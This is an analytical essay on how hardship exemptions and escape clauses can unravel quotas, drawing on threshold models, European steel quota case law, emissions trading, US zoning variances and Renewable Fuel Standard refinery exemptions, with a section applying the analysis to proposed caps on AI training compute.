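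Chains like this can be very sensitive to small differences between the parties. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used a riot to explain why. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person breaks a window, a second joins, and eventually everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

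The ten producers have thresholds from 0 to 9. Suppose the second producer is slightly more efficient and breaks even at 95 euros instead of 98, which raises its threshold from 1 to 2. After the first claim the price is 97, nobody else is losing money, and the total stays at 730 tonnes. Refusing the second claim in the original example would also stop the chain, but it would deny an exemption to a producer with a genuine case.

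If a share r of the parties has claimed so far, the share claiming in the next round is F(r), the fraction whose thresholds are at or below r. The chain stops once F(r) equals r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above. A regulator who knew only the average level of hardship in an industry could not tell whether a few parties or nearly all of them would claim the exemption.

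Chance also affects whether a quota survives its escape clause. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds for joining a riot, from 0 to 99 percent, are equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. More than half of those crowds would produce no rioters or just one, because they happen to lack someone with a low enough threshold to start or continue the chain. The history of quotas calls for similar caution, because a quota may survive thanks to a chance gap between two members' thresholds, even if most members were close to claiming the exemption, while another may collapse although its members were hardly any worse off.

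Such a gap is an unreliable safeguard. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the ten-producer example, if the authority approved one claim by mistake, two producers would be exempt instead of one, the price would fall to 94, and the chain would run past the gap to the end.

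In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done. Expectations alone can also lead to the use of an escape clause, as Maurice Obstfeld showed in *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses* (1996; journal version 1997). A government that fixes its exchange rate promises not to devalue its currency, and an escape clause lets it do so in an emergency, with some political damage. Suppose that damage is 10. If workers expect the rate to hold, they accept modest wages and unemployment stays low. The government would gain only 6 by devaluing, so it keeps the rate, as workers expected. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect themselves from rising prices, and employers cut jobs. The government would then gain 14 by devaluing, so it devalues, again as workers expected.

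The clause can therefore bring on the crisis it was meant for. Obstfeld concluded that a well-designed escape clause can improve matters in principle, but that governments have difficulty making its limits credible. An arrangement that only makes devaluation politically damaging may do good, or may be far worse than a rate that nobody can change. A switch from one outcome to the other can look like a sudden speculative attack.

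The same can happen under a quota if the authority accepts forecasts of hardship. If every producer expects the other nine to win exemptions, each expects a price of 73 euros. Even the most efficient producer needs 74, so all ten can honestly forecast a loss. A gap between thresholds doesn't prevent this, because no producer waits for another to go first. If the authority accepts only losses that have already happened, expectations alone cannot start the chain, but relief may come too late for a producer that really is about to fail. GATT's safeguard clause covers threatened as well as actual injury from imports, so it is open to claims based on forecasts.

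In this example, closing the exemptions makes claims spread faster than they did when exemptions were open. The price stays at 100 euros, but the other producers spread their fixed costs over fewer tonnes. After the first exemption, the producer that needed 98 euros needs 100.5. By the time three producers are exempt, two more are losing money, and once those two are exempt, the remaining five are losing money too. Rivals have a motive to contest weak applications, which might slow the spread, but none of the applications here is weak.

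AI developers already describe a similar dependence on one another. Their employees wrote in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An escape clause that released a developer whenever a rival pulled ahead would make that pressure a legal ground for exemption.

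### When one excess is enough

The quota in the example cuts output by 300 tonnes. Each producer that claims the open exemption adds back 30 tonnes, a tenth of the cut. Many limits meant to support prices or reduce pollution work roughly like this, because the harm grows with the total. The authority can therefore tolerate a few mistaken grants, but while two claims would undo only a fifth of the cut, ten would undo all of it.

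Some advocates of compute caps fear a different kind of harm. Scher and colleagues start from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If that is right, a single exempted training run could be enough to cause extinction. Whether every developer can claim an exemption would then matter less than whether any exemption should be granted.

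Scher and colleagues note that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempted run carried that risk. If the risks were independent, two runs would carry a 19 percent chance of extinction and ten would carry a 65 percent chance. But the danger might depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce AI systems that people can control. In that case ten runs would be no riskier than one, and a regulator that had granted the first exemption would gain little safety by refusing the rest.

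Exemption claims that are easy to make are a more serious problem when one excess can be fatal. Suppose officials wrongly approve only one dangerous run in 100. If developers submit 50 dangerous runs, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39 percent. Under a production quota, the same error rate would hardly change total output.

A compute cap can involve both kinds of harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the danger as a permanent loss of human control over AI and distinguishes "step risk" from "state risk". Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly developers make it, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. State risk builds up with every month that models of a given capability are in use. An exemption that lets a developer exceed the highest permitted capability adds a step that nobody would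 otherwise take. An exemption that only lets it reach a permitted level sooner adds no step and shortens exposure to state risk along the way, but it leaves safety researchers less time to prepare.

An exemption also speeds up research by a smaller proportion than it increases compute. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so an exemption that doubled a developer's research compute would speed up its research by about 41 percent.

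Counting exemptions, as in the ten-producer example, is not enough when a limit is meant to slow development, because the fastest developer determines when a new capability arrives. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect that year to be too short to make AI safe and would use it to set up a more durable regime. If the leader won an exemption, most of the year could be lost even if the other nine developers kept to the cap. An exemption for a developer far behind the leader might not shorten the delay at all.

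Not every run above a compute cap is likely to be catastrophic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs as large as some that developers have already completed without catastrophe, so its threshold includes a safety margin. An exemption with its own ceiling within that margin would probably do only incremental harm, for example by helping developers improve their methods. But nobody knows how wide the margin is, and better algorithms narrow it each year.

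## How have courts answered hardship claims under quotas?

The European Community limited steel production from 1980 to 1988, and its quotas included an exemption for firms in exceptional difficulties. Nearly the whole industry was in difficulty, so the Community's Court of Justice had to decide which firms' difficulties qualified. The same problem has since come up in Europe over carbon emissions, and American courts have faced it in zoning and water pollution cases.

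### Steel quotas and their hardship clause

The treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community let the European Commission impose production quotas if it found a "manifest crisis". *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1981), which proposes a ruling to the Court but doesn't decide the case, describes why the Commission found one in autumn 1980. Demand for steel had dropped suddenly, mills were running far below capacity, and prices were falling while costs rose. The quotas took effect on 31 October.

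The Commission calculated a firm's quota from its output in comparable months between July 1977 and June 1980. It cut this reference output by a percentage, the abatement rate, which it set each quarter for each product group. In one case before the Court of Justice, a firm had a reference output of 80,803 tonnes of hot-rolled strip. The abatement rate was 35.62 percent, so its quota was 52,021 tonnes. A separate delivery quota limited how much of its steel a firm could sell inside the Community. It had to sell the rest abroad, where prices were lower.

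Firms could exceed a quota by 3 percent without penalty and carry part of an unused quota into the next quarter. They could also buy quota from each other, as one Italian steelmaker did in a case before the Court of Justice. The Commission generally fined firms 75 ECU a tonne for any further excess (the ECU was the Community's unit of account, later replaced by the euro).

In February 1983 a British minister told Parliament that the Commission had so far fined two companies for the last quarter of 1980, and four, seven, nine and one for the successive quarters of 1981 (Hansard, 1983). The last figure was incomplete, because a month later the Commission fined the Dutch steelmaker Estel for that quarter.

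The hardship clause was Article 14 of the Commission's decision. In 1980 it was short and vague. If the restrictions caused a firm "exceptional problems", it could send the Commission its case with supporting documents, and the Commission would adapt the rules "where appropriate". By 1984 the conditions were stricter, but the clause provided that the Commission "shall" adjust the quota of any firm that met them. The firm's difficulties had to result from the size of the abatement rate for a particular category of products. The firm also must not have received state aid to cover operating losses in the previous 12 months, broken the price rules, or left a fine unpaid.

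The condition on state aid kept changing. A version from July 1983 excluded any firm that had received aid, unless the aid was for closing plants. Later versions excluded only firms that had received aid for operating losses. The Court approved that exclusion in 1985 because the quotas were meant to push the industry to restructure. A firm whose government covers its losses can put off closing old mills, and extra quota might let it wait longer.

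### Necessity as an excuse

A steelmaker that failed to get relief, or never asked for it, could exceed its limit and plead hardship when fined. Steelmakers had already pleaded hardship under an earlier measure, the minimum prices the Commission set for concrete reinforcing bars in May 1977. A group of producers, many of them Italian, sold below those prices. Capotorti (1979) notes in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Capotorti* that almost all of them admitted it.

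The producers argued that the minimum prices would have reduced their sales so much that they would have had to cut production sharply. A large steel company could make up the loss on other products, but a small mill that made only reinforcing bars had high fixed costs and could stay in business only by running at full capacity. The producers pleaded necessity, force majeure (an outside event that prevents compliance) and legitimate self-protection, and Capotorti complained that some of them had confused the three.

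In *Valsabbia* (March 1980), the Court of Justice upheld the minimum prices and rejected the pleas of necessity. Another steelmaker, Lucchini, then dropped its claim that such price rules were unlawful, according to an opinion in its case before the Court (1980).

In another price case before the Court of Justice, a steelmaker argued that the crisis in the sector had made it impossible to hold a fixed price for more than two days. Every other steelmaker was selling into the same market, so if the crisis excused this one, it would probably have excused them all.

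The Court had used a version of the collapse argument as early as 1962, in *Acciaiere Ferriere E Fonderie Di Modena v ECSC High Authority*. Steelmakers had to publish their prices and keep to them, but they could "align" a price with a competitor's lower one. The Court accepted alignment as an exception to the rule on list prices, but said that it "must not divest that principle of all effect". It therefore rejected only the reading that would have let a firm cut its price quietly and call the cut an alignment afterwards. It also read self-protection narrowly, to cover only an act essential to ward off a danger to the person acting.

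The German steelmaker Klöckner asked for a larger quota under Article 14, and the Commission refused on 19 October 1981. Nine days later, the Commission fined it for exceeding its existing quota. In the Court of Justice's *Klöcknerwerke v Commission* (1983), Klöckner argued that the Commission had misunderstood what exceptional difficulties were, had underestimated its capacity, and had a duty to guarantee each firm a minimum level of plant use. Against the fine, it argued that it had faced an emergency and had been promised that it would not have to pay. The Court dismissed its claims. Klöckner argued only necessity in a second case that year, the Court of Justice's *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1983), and lost again.

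Accepting necessity as an excuse would have been hard to reconcile with the quotas, because the Commission could impose them only in a manifest crisis, when many other mills could have made the same plea. The excuse would also have had no upper limit, since a firm that pleaded necessity had already chosen how many extra tonnes to make, a decision that Article 14 left to the Commission.

### 3,851 tonnes

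The Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983) came between the two Klöckner judgments and shows that the Court could apply the rule strictly while being lenient about the penalty. In November 1980 the Commission told Thyssen, another German steelmaker, that it could make 1,159,701 tonnes of hot-rolled strip that quarter. That figure was wrong, and the Commission sent the correct one, 1,227,736 tonnes, on 17 December, too late in the quarter for Thyssen to use all of it. Counting the 3 percent margin, Thyssen ended the year 12,673 tonnes below what it could lawfully have made.

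In the next quarter, Thyssen went over its limit by 3,851 tonnes. It had sold the steel to Stahlwerke Bochum, which needed it to keep producing electrical sheet. The Commission fined Thyssen 75 ECU per tonne, a total of 288,825 ECU.

The Court rejected all of Thyssen's defences. Thyssen could not rely on its customer's need, because a third party's necessity does not excuse a firm from its own quota. The Court left open what role necessity might play in Community law in general. Officials had allegedly promised not to fine Thyssen, but no official can validly promise not to apply the law. The Commission's delay was wrongful, but it did not entitle a firm to break the rules. The Court also rejected the argument that the excess was too small to matter, because the 3 percent margin already allowed for small excesses.

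The Court then reduced the fine to 5 ECU. The Commission had argued that it had to charge 75 ECU a tonne, but under its own decision this was "generally" the rate, which left room for unusual cases. Thyssen's case was unusual because the company had lost production it was entitled to through the Commission's mistake.

This kind of leniency is much less dangerous to a quota than an exemption, because Thyssen could not count on it in advance and the next firm to exceed its quota could not cite the judgment as permission. But it comes only after a breach, so it is of little use to a cautious firm that obeys its quota and goes out of business.

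In the Court of Justice case *Estel v Commission* (1984), the Commission gave its own reason for strictness. A purpose exemption allowed firms extra quota for steel they supplied for certain welded tubes. Estel asked for 96,643 tonnes and got 84,343. The Commission said the other 12,300 tonnes were already in Estel's ordinary quota, so granting them would have counted them twice. Estel wanted to set the unused allowance against excess production of other steel. The Commission called this a lack of solidarity, because it would have given Estel a larger quota at the expense of other firms. The Commission had fined Estel 82.5 ECU a tonne on 26,466 tonnes, or about 2.2 million ECU. The rate included a 10% increase because Estel had also exceeded its quotas in the previous quarter.

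### Can a profitable firm suffer hardship?

The Commission could also be too strict. Heavy steel sections made up 16 percent of the output of Stahlwerke Peine-Salzgitter, a German firm. By 1984, its delivery quota limited its sales inside the Community to 44 percent of the heavy sections it was allowed to make, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Gulmann* (Gulmann, 1993). That was a fifth below the Community average, and the firm had to sell the rest at low prices elsewhere.

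The Commission accepted that this was an exceptional difficulty and gave Peine-Salzgitter extra quota for three quarters in 1984. It stopped in 1985, saying that the firm as a whole was now making a profit and had received German state aid, which the Commission classed as aid for operating losses.

In *Stahlwerke Peine-Salzgitter AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1988), the Court of Justice rejected both of the Commission's reasons for refusing extra quota. Article 14 concerned difficulties caused by the abatement rate "for a certain category of products", so the Commission could consider only heavy sections, not what the firm earned on its other products. The Commission's files also showed that it had given extra quota to several other firms that were profitable, which undermined its case.

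As for the aid, almost any subsidy reduces a firm's losses, so the Commission's reading would have excluded nearly every firm that received one. The Court looked instead at why Germany had paid the money and on what terms. It was for writing off plant that the firm was closing, an independent auditor had checked the restructuring plan, and the firm might have to repay if it abandoned the closures. (The International Court of Justice later took a comparable interest in design when it judged whether Japan's whaling was really for research.)

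The ruling that profitable firms could qualify makes sense because Article 14 was not written as a rescue fund. Gulmann called it an equity clause, meant to soften the effects of the other rules where they fell unfairly. The quotas relied on sales patterns from the late 1970s, and by 1985 those patterns no longer fitted some firms. On this view, the extra tonnes corrected a mistake in the formula, so there was little reason to deny them to a firm because it was profitable. The same reasoning limits the clause. The Court of Justice said that the Commission could consider only difficulties resulting directly from the quota system, so a firm could not use Article 14 to pass on the cost of a bad investment.

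By then the problem was too large for individual exemptions to fix. In September 1985 the Commission called a correction indispensable and proposed that no firm's ratio of delivery quota to production quota fall more than 10 percent below the Community average. The Council, which represents the member governments, refused to agree, and the Commission left the ratios unchanged. The Court ruled in a companion case that the Commission had not needed the Council's agreement and had misused its powers by failing to act.

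Some steelmakers were still bound by quotas after that victory. Another steelmaker, Finsider, later argued that it could not have exceeded its 1988 quotas because they were invalid. The Court of Justice pointed out that its earlier judgment had not annulled the Commission's power to set quotas.

Both judgments in Peine-Salzgitter's favor came on 14 July 1988, two weeks after the quota system ended, so the Commission could no longer compensate the firm with extra quota. An official said the Commission had no means to pay cash either, and later suggested that it might overlook some alleged quota excesses from 1986 if the firm gave up further legal action. Peine-Salzgitter instead sued for about 77.6 million German marks.

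In *Stahlwerke Peine-Salzgitter AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance, a lower court created to take over some of the Court of Justice's work, found the Commission at fault. It called the Commission's error about the state aid inexcusable and said the Commission should have known from earlier judgments not to rely on overall profit. It did not yet award damages, because the treaty first gave the Commission a chance to offer fair redress. The Commission appealed. Gulmann advised the Court of Justice to uphold the finding of fault for the whole period from 1985 to mid-1988, and the judgment of May 1993 left the Commission liable for the ratios it had failed to correct.

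To win damages, the firm had to show "special" harm, meaning that it belonged to a small, identifiable group whose losses went beyond the normal risks of the steel business. Every steelmaker had lost something, so this requirement excluded firms that had only taken their share of the general cuts.

The prospect of damages also means that officials who want to stay out of court will tend to grant relief, unless exemptions are closed and rivals can see which of them are losing tonnes. A wrongly refused firm knows exactly what it lost and has good reason to sue, whereas the loss from wrongly granted relief is spread over all the other producers, each of which may lose too little to bother.

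### When relief comes out of a fixed total

Germany tried to add a hardship clause to a limit of this closed kind. Under the EU's emissions trading system, a cap-and-trade scheme, factories and power stations must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Governments give some allowances away. From 2013, a factory's free share depended on common benchmarks, which the Commission based on the most efficient tenth of plants making the same product. A German statute promised more free allowances to companies that would suffer unreasonable hardship under these benchmarks.

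Two of the companies that applied were DK Recycling, which recovers iron and zinc from steelworks waste, and Romonta, which extracts wax from lignite. Both said the benchmarks left them so short of free allowances that their survival was at risk. In 2013 the Commission refused to let Germany give them extra allowances, and the companies sued.

Two companies lost their final appeals over a hardship clause in 2016, in *DK Recycling und Roheisen v Commission* and *Romonta v Commission*. In *DK Recycling*, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not add such a clause because it only had the power to fill in the scheme's details. The EU's legislators had chosen uniform rules for each sector, and assessing each company's circumstances would have changed an essential part of the scheme. The legislators could have written a hardship clause themselves. The Court did not examine whether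 the hardship was real.

Because the total was fixed, any extra allowances Germany gave its factories would also have affected other countries. Free allowances for industry had their own ceiling, and when the benchmarks produced a larger sum, a correction factor cut every factory's share by the same percentage. The cut was initially set at about 6 percent for 2013, rising to about 18 percent for 2020. If Romonta had received more within that ceiling, factories elsewhere in Europe would have received slightly less.

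Refusal was also less final here than under a pure production quota, because DK Recycling and Romonta could still emit as much as they liked if they bought the allowances on the market. They were in effect asking for money, and a government that wants to keep such a company alive may have other ways to provide it, subject to EU state aid rules. A regulator can be stricter about hardship where firms can trade their limits.

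### Firms that cannot afford to comply

The US Supreme Court dealt with inability to pay in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980). The Clean Water Act required industrial plants to meet, by 1977, pollution limits based on the best practicable technology in use at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed exceptions for plants that were fundamentally different from those it had studied when setting the limits, but refused them to plants that simply couldn't afford the equipment. Quarry and coal companies challenged the refusal.

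The Court sided with the agency. Congress had allowed relief based on a plant's economic capability from the stricter limits that would apply later, but not from the 1977 limits. It knew that some plants would close and accepted that. The Court also reasoned that an exception for plants that could not afford to comply would defeat the purpose of the standard. The plants with the worst equipment would face the highest costs, so they would be the first to qualify and could then continue the practices that the EPA had rejected when it set the standard.

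If a hardship test exempts the firms whose conduct most needs to change, even a few exemptions can do disproportionate damage. This is a stronger objection than the worry that too many firms will apply. Under pollution and safety rules, the firms least able to comply may also be the most dangerous. A production quota has less of this problem when a tonne from a struggling mill counts the same as any other.

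The decision was based on what Congress had written, so it doesn't establish that hardship exemptions are always a mistake. Congress later gave small oil refineries a hardship exemption from a fuel rule, and the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption too.

### Hardship peculiar to the applicant

American zoning law deals most directly with hardship that everybody shares. A zoning ordinance limits what owners may build in each district, but a local board can grant a variance, which lets an owner depart from the ordinance because of "unnecessary hardship". Most owners could earn more without the ordinance, so most suffer hardship if the term is read loosely.

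In *Otto v. Steinhilber* (1939), New York's highest court considered a variance for a skating rink in a residential zone and set out what an owner must prove:

- the land cannot yield a reasonable return under any use that the ordinance allows there;
- the owner's plight comes from unique circumstances, not from general conditions in the neighborhood;
- the new use will not alter the essential character of the area.

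The owner of the proposed rink had not met this test, and the court overturned the variance.

The requirement of unique circumstances keeps the exemption small. Suppose traffic has made a whole street unpleasant to live on and nobody will buy the houses. Every owner has a real grievance, but none qualifies under *Otto*. If the ordinance is unreasonable for the whole street, the owners should ask the local legislature to change it or challenge it in court. The board can help only an owner whose own plot is unusual, such as a strip of rock too narrow for a house. Such plots are rare, so the board can be generous to their owners without changing the character of the district.

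New York later put the test into its statutes and added that owners must not have created the hardship themselves. This stops buyers from getting restricted land cheaply and then claiming hardship because of the restriction.

Many boards have paid little attention to such tests. Jesse Dukeminier and Clyde Stapleton criticized the board in Lexington, Kentucky, in their 1962 article *The Zoning Board of Adjustment: A Case Study in Misrule*. David Owens surveyed local governments in North Carolina for a 2004 article and found that boards granted roughly seven in ten variance requests. This rate doesn't prove that boards ignored the law, since owners with hopeless cases may not apply and many variances are for trivial things like a porch slightly too close to the road. Still, it is hard to believe that so many applicants faced unique hardship.

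This can easily happen because the applicant comes to the hearing in person with a sympathetic story, and often no one comes to oppose it. Courts review only the few decisions that someone appeals, so the strict wording in *Otto* protects a neighborhood only if the neighbors are willing to sue, as they were over the skating rink.

### One shock, several tests

All these courts refused to treat hardship as a general excuse, but they would have refused different applicants. Suppose a jump in fuel prices brought eight of the ten producers with 70-tonne quotas close to bankruptcy. The defence of necessity that Klöckner wanted might have excused all eight, as might the German clause on emissions. Under *Otto*, none of the eight would qualify, because their plight is general. Under Article 14 as the Court read it, hardship from fuel prices would not count, because the quota did not cause it. After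 *National Crushed Stone*, an American agency could turn all eight away unless the legislature had made inability to pay a ground for relief.

Suppose that one of the two healthy producers has an unusually bad quota because its reference years included a long strike. If the quota had left it in exceptional difficulties with one product, it might well have won under Article 14, however much it earned on others. Under the German clause it would have had little chance, because the benchmarks did not threaten its survival. *Otto* is partly consistent with the steel judgment, since its test is whether the land can earn a return, not whether the owner is rich. The courts differ here mainly because some clauses were meant to correct a rule that fitted one party badly, while others were meant to keep failing firms alive.

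If a test excludes shared hardship, the eight producers still suffer it and have to ask whoever sets the limit to loosen it for everyone. The Commission could do that quickly because it set a new abatement rate every quarter. A New York landowner had to wait for the local legislature to rezone, which could take much longer, and until then only the board that granted variances could help.

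## What happened where hardship relief was widely granted?

European and American judges mostly kept hardship relief narrow, but some agencies and legislatures have been far more generous. The best-documented case is the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) in the United States, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007. The RFS sets a minimum rather than a maximum. It requires refiners and importers to blend a set amount of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol or soybean-oil diesel, into the country's gasoline and diesel.

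Relief from a production quota lets a steelworks make more steel, whereas relief from a minimum reduces the amount of renewable fuel a refinery owes. The exemption is open if nobody makes up the shortfall and the national requirement falls, and closed if other refiners have to make it up.

Refiners use tradable credits to prove compliance. Each gallon of ethanol comes with one credit, and a refiner can collect credits by blending renewable fuel or buy them from someone who did.

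### Who can claim, and for what

Only refineries that process at most 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day may apply for a hardship exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, 53 of the country's 132 refineries were that small at the start of 2019 and held about 12 percent of its refining capacity. The size limit applies to each refinery, not to the company that owns it. Refineries owned by Marathon and Chevron won exemptions in 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*.

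Congress exempted all small refineries from the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) until 2011. Under EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025), only refineries that received that first exemption may ask for another, which limits how much exemptions can reduce the renewable fuel requirement. Even if every small refinery won a full exemption and no one else made up the difference, the requirement would fall by only about an eighth.

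After 2011, a small refinery could petition EPA "at any time" for relief from "disproportionate economic hardship". Congress did not define the phrase, but it told EPA to consult the Department of Energy, which had to study whether small refineries suffered such hardship. In 2009 the department found that none did, because they could all buy credits in a competitive market. Congress asked it to redo the study with input from the refineries.

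The second study, in 2011, gave each refinery two scores. The first measured whether the RFS hit it harder than the rest of the industry, based on factors such as access to capital and profit margins. The second measured whether compliance threatened its viability. A refinery had to exceed a threshold on both, and 14 did. The requirement that hardship be "disproportionate" resembles the zoning courts' requirement that it be peculiar to the applicant, but a refinery's hardship also had to be serious to exceed the second threshold.

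In December 2015, Congress loosened the test by directing the department to recommend a half exemption for any refinery that exceeded the threshold on either score. EPA turned these half exemptions into full ones, so a refinery in no danger of closing could escape its whole obligation. EPA later acknowledged that a substantial number of the refineries recommended for relief had shown no threat to their viability.

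The table shows how many exemptions EPA granted for each year's fuel and how many credits the refineries no longer owed. The 2018 figures come from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018*, the 2019 to 2024 figures from EPA's August 2025 decisions, and the rest from EPA's published data and announcements.

| Year of the fuel | Exemptions | Credits no longer owed |
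|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | fewer than 10 a year | 0.2 to 0.3 billion a year |
| 2016 | 19 | 0.79 billion |
| 2017 | 35 | 1.82 billion |
| 2018 | 31 | 1.43 billion |
| 2019 | 29 | 1.46 billion |
| 2020 | 24 | 0.77 billion |
| 2021 | 21 | 0.91 billion |
| 2022 | 20 | 0.76 billion |
| 2023 | 21 | 0.68 billion |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.71 billion |
| 2025 | 29 | 1.76 billion |

The figures for 2021 to 2024 are too low because they leave out 14 exemptions that EPA (2025) granted for those years in November 2025. By the agency's later count, these raised the total for 2023 and 2024 from 1.4 billion credits to 1.9 billion. The drop after 2019 is also partly due to EPA resuming half exemptions.

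### Who makes up the missing fuel?

EPA turns the national requirement into a percentage, and each refiner multiplies that percentage by its own sales of gasoline and diesel. In simplified form, the percentage is

R ÷ (F − E)

where R is the renewable fuel required, F is all the gasoline and diesel that EPA expects refiners and importers to sell, and E is the part it expects to come from exempt refineries.

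Suppose R is 10 billion gallons and F is 100 billion, and that refineries selling 10 billion gallons win exemptions. The effect of these exemptions depends on how many EPA expected when it set the percentage.

| Exempt fuel EPA expected | Percentage | Renewable fuel the other refiners owe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 billion gallons |
| 5 billion gallons | 10.5% | 9.5 billion gallons |
| 10 billion gallons | 11.1% | 10 billion gallons |

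The exemptions have their full effect on the amount of renewable fuel owed in the first row and no effect in the last. A forecast can also be too high. If EPA expected 10 billion gallons of exempt fuel but granted no exemptions, refiners would owe 11.1 billion gallons of renewable fuel, more than the requirement.

Until 2019, EPA set each year's renewable fuel percentage by counting only the exemptions it had already granted, but it granted most exemptions afterward. For 2018, it set the percentage at 10.67 and assumed no fuel would be exempt. It then exempted 13.4 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, which reduced the renewable fuel requirement by 1.43 billion gallons. Hydrocarbon Engineering reported that this was 7.4 percent of the year's total requirement.

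This is hard to avoid because EPA is supposed to set the percentage by the end of November before the year begins, but it asks refineries to support their petitions with three quarters of financial results from the year itself. In December 2019 EPA therefore changed the formula to include a forecast of exemptions it had not yet granted. If EPA grants an exemption after setting the percentage, the exemption is now closed only if EPA had forecast it, and otherwise open.

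### From 31 exemptions to none and back

The first serious check on the exemptions came in January 2020, when the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down three of them in a lawsuit by biofuel producers. It held that a refinery could get an "extension" only if it had been exempt in every earlier year. Few refineries had, and their number could only have fallen, because a refinery that missed one year could never have qualified again. In *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three, holding that a refinery may receive an extension even after a gap in its exemptions.

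The Tenth Circuit had given two other reasons, which the Supreme Court did not review. One was that EPA had counted hardship from other causes, such as a bad year for the whole industry. The other was that EPA had ignored its own view that refiners pass the cost of credits on to their customers.

Under a new administration, EPA used that view to justify denying every petition. In April and June 2022 it denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries, including the 31 it had granted for 2018, though it excused the refineries behind those 31 from buying the missing credits. It denied another 26 petitions in 2023.

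Suppose, for example, that the percentage is 10 and a credit costs a dollar. A refinery that sells 100 million gallons needs 10 million credits, which cost it 10 million dollars. But all its competitors face the same cost of 10 cents a gallon, so the market price of fuel rises by 10 cents and the refinery gets its 10 million dollars back. A refiner that blends its own ethanol has no advantage, because competition forces it to sell the blended fuel at a discount equal to the value of the credit. By this reasoning, no refinery bears a disproportionate cost, so none can qualify for an exemption. An exempt refinery would collect the extra 10 cents a gallon without having to buy credits.

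EPA exempted no one on the grounds that everyone bears the burden, the same premise that leads to exempting everyone in the collapse argument.

The courts did not accept this as a ground for refusing every petition. The Fifth Circuit threw out some of the denials in 2023, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that the case belonged in the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit had already thrown out the 2022 denials in *Sinclair Wyoming Refining v. EPA* (2024). It held that EPA had considered only the cost of compliance, when Congress had told it to consider economic hardship and "other economic factors". The court said the RFS had to contribute to the hardship but didn't have to be its only cause. It also found that EPA had not shown that each refinery recovered its costs in each year.

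In a different case in 2025, the same court accepted that refiners can generally pass the cost on. The two rulings are compatible because a refinery in a remote part of the national market may still be unable to do so. EPA says that to identify such refineries it would need detailed, even daily, prices from each refinery and all its competitors, which it doesn't have. This is the situation Beshkar and Bond analyzed for tariffs, in which proof costs too much for an authority to apply a strict test.

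Under another new administration, EPA went back to using the Energy Department's scores. In August 2025 it decided 175 petitions at once, granting full relief on 63 and half relief on 77. It did so even though it still believed that refiners recover their costs nationally, and it conceded that the department's viability score, which assumes they recover nothing, probably overstates the burden.

For many applicants, the relief came too late to help much. Almost three quarters of the 5.34 billion credits in the August decisions were for 2022 or earlier. Refineries that had already handed in credits for those years got them back expired, and could use them only to meet outstanding obligations from past years.

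### Credit prices and fuel volumes

A late exemption leaves unused credits in the market but can't change how much ethanol drivers have already burned. Refiners may use a credit for the year of the fuel or the next year, and can cover up to a fifth of an obligation with the previous year's credits. In *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), a proposal published that September, EPA warned that refiners could use the freed credits instead of buying new renewable fuel, which would lower both production and credit prices.

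When exemptions first multiplied, the price of ethanol credits fell from around 70 cents at the start of 2018 to less than 20 cents that autumn. News of the exemptions was a major reason, though traders were also reacting to other proposals to weaken the RFS.

The effect on fuel volumes is less obvious. In *Small Refinery Exemptions and Ethanol Demand Destruction* (2018), Scott Irwin, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, found little sign that refiners were blending less ethanol. Ethanol is usually cheap enough that they mix it into gasoline at about 10 percent with or without a mandate. The following year, he argued that the exemptions reduced biodiesel use instead. Biodiesel costs more than ordinary diesel, so refiners use some of it only because they need the credits. An exemption worth 7 percent of the requirement can therefore cut demand for biodiesel by much more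 than 7 percent.

Research on who pays for the credits mostly supports EPA's view of the national market. In *The Pass-Through of RIN Prices to Wholesale and Retail Fuels under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2017), Christopher Knittel, Ben Meiselman and James Stock found that wholesale fuel prices reflected nearly the full cost of the credits. If so, much of the value of an exemption is a windfall. At the 2026 standard of 15.5 percent, a refinery selling 100 million gallons owes 15.5 million credits. An ethanol credit cost $2.07 on 31 August 2026, so an exemption would save the refinery about $32 million at that price. Preparing a petition costs very little by comparison, and refineries that don't need relief have as much reason to apply as those that do.

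### Sending other refiners the bill

Biofuel producers wanted EPA to make other refiners replace the exempted fuel. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the final rule for 2026 and 2027, requires this for 70 percent of the exemptions for 2023 to 2025. EPA put the total for those three years at 2.89 billion credits, with 1.9 billion for 2023 and 2024 and the rest forecast for 2025.

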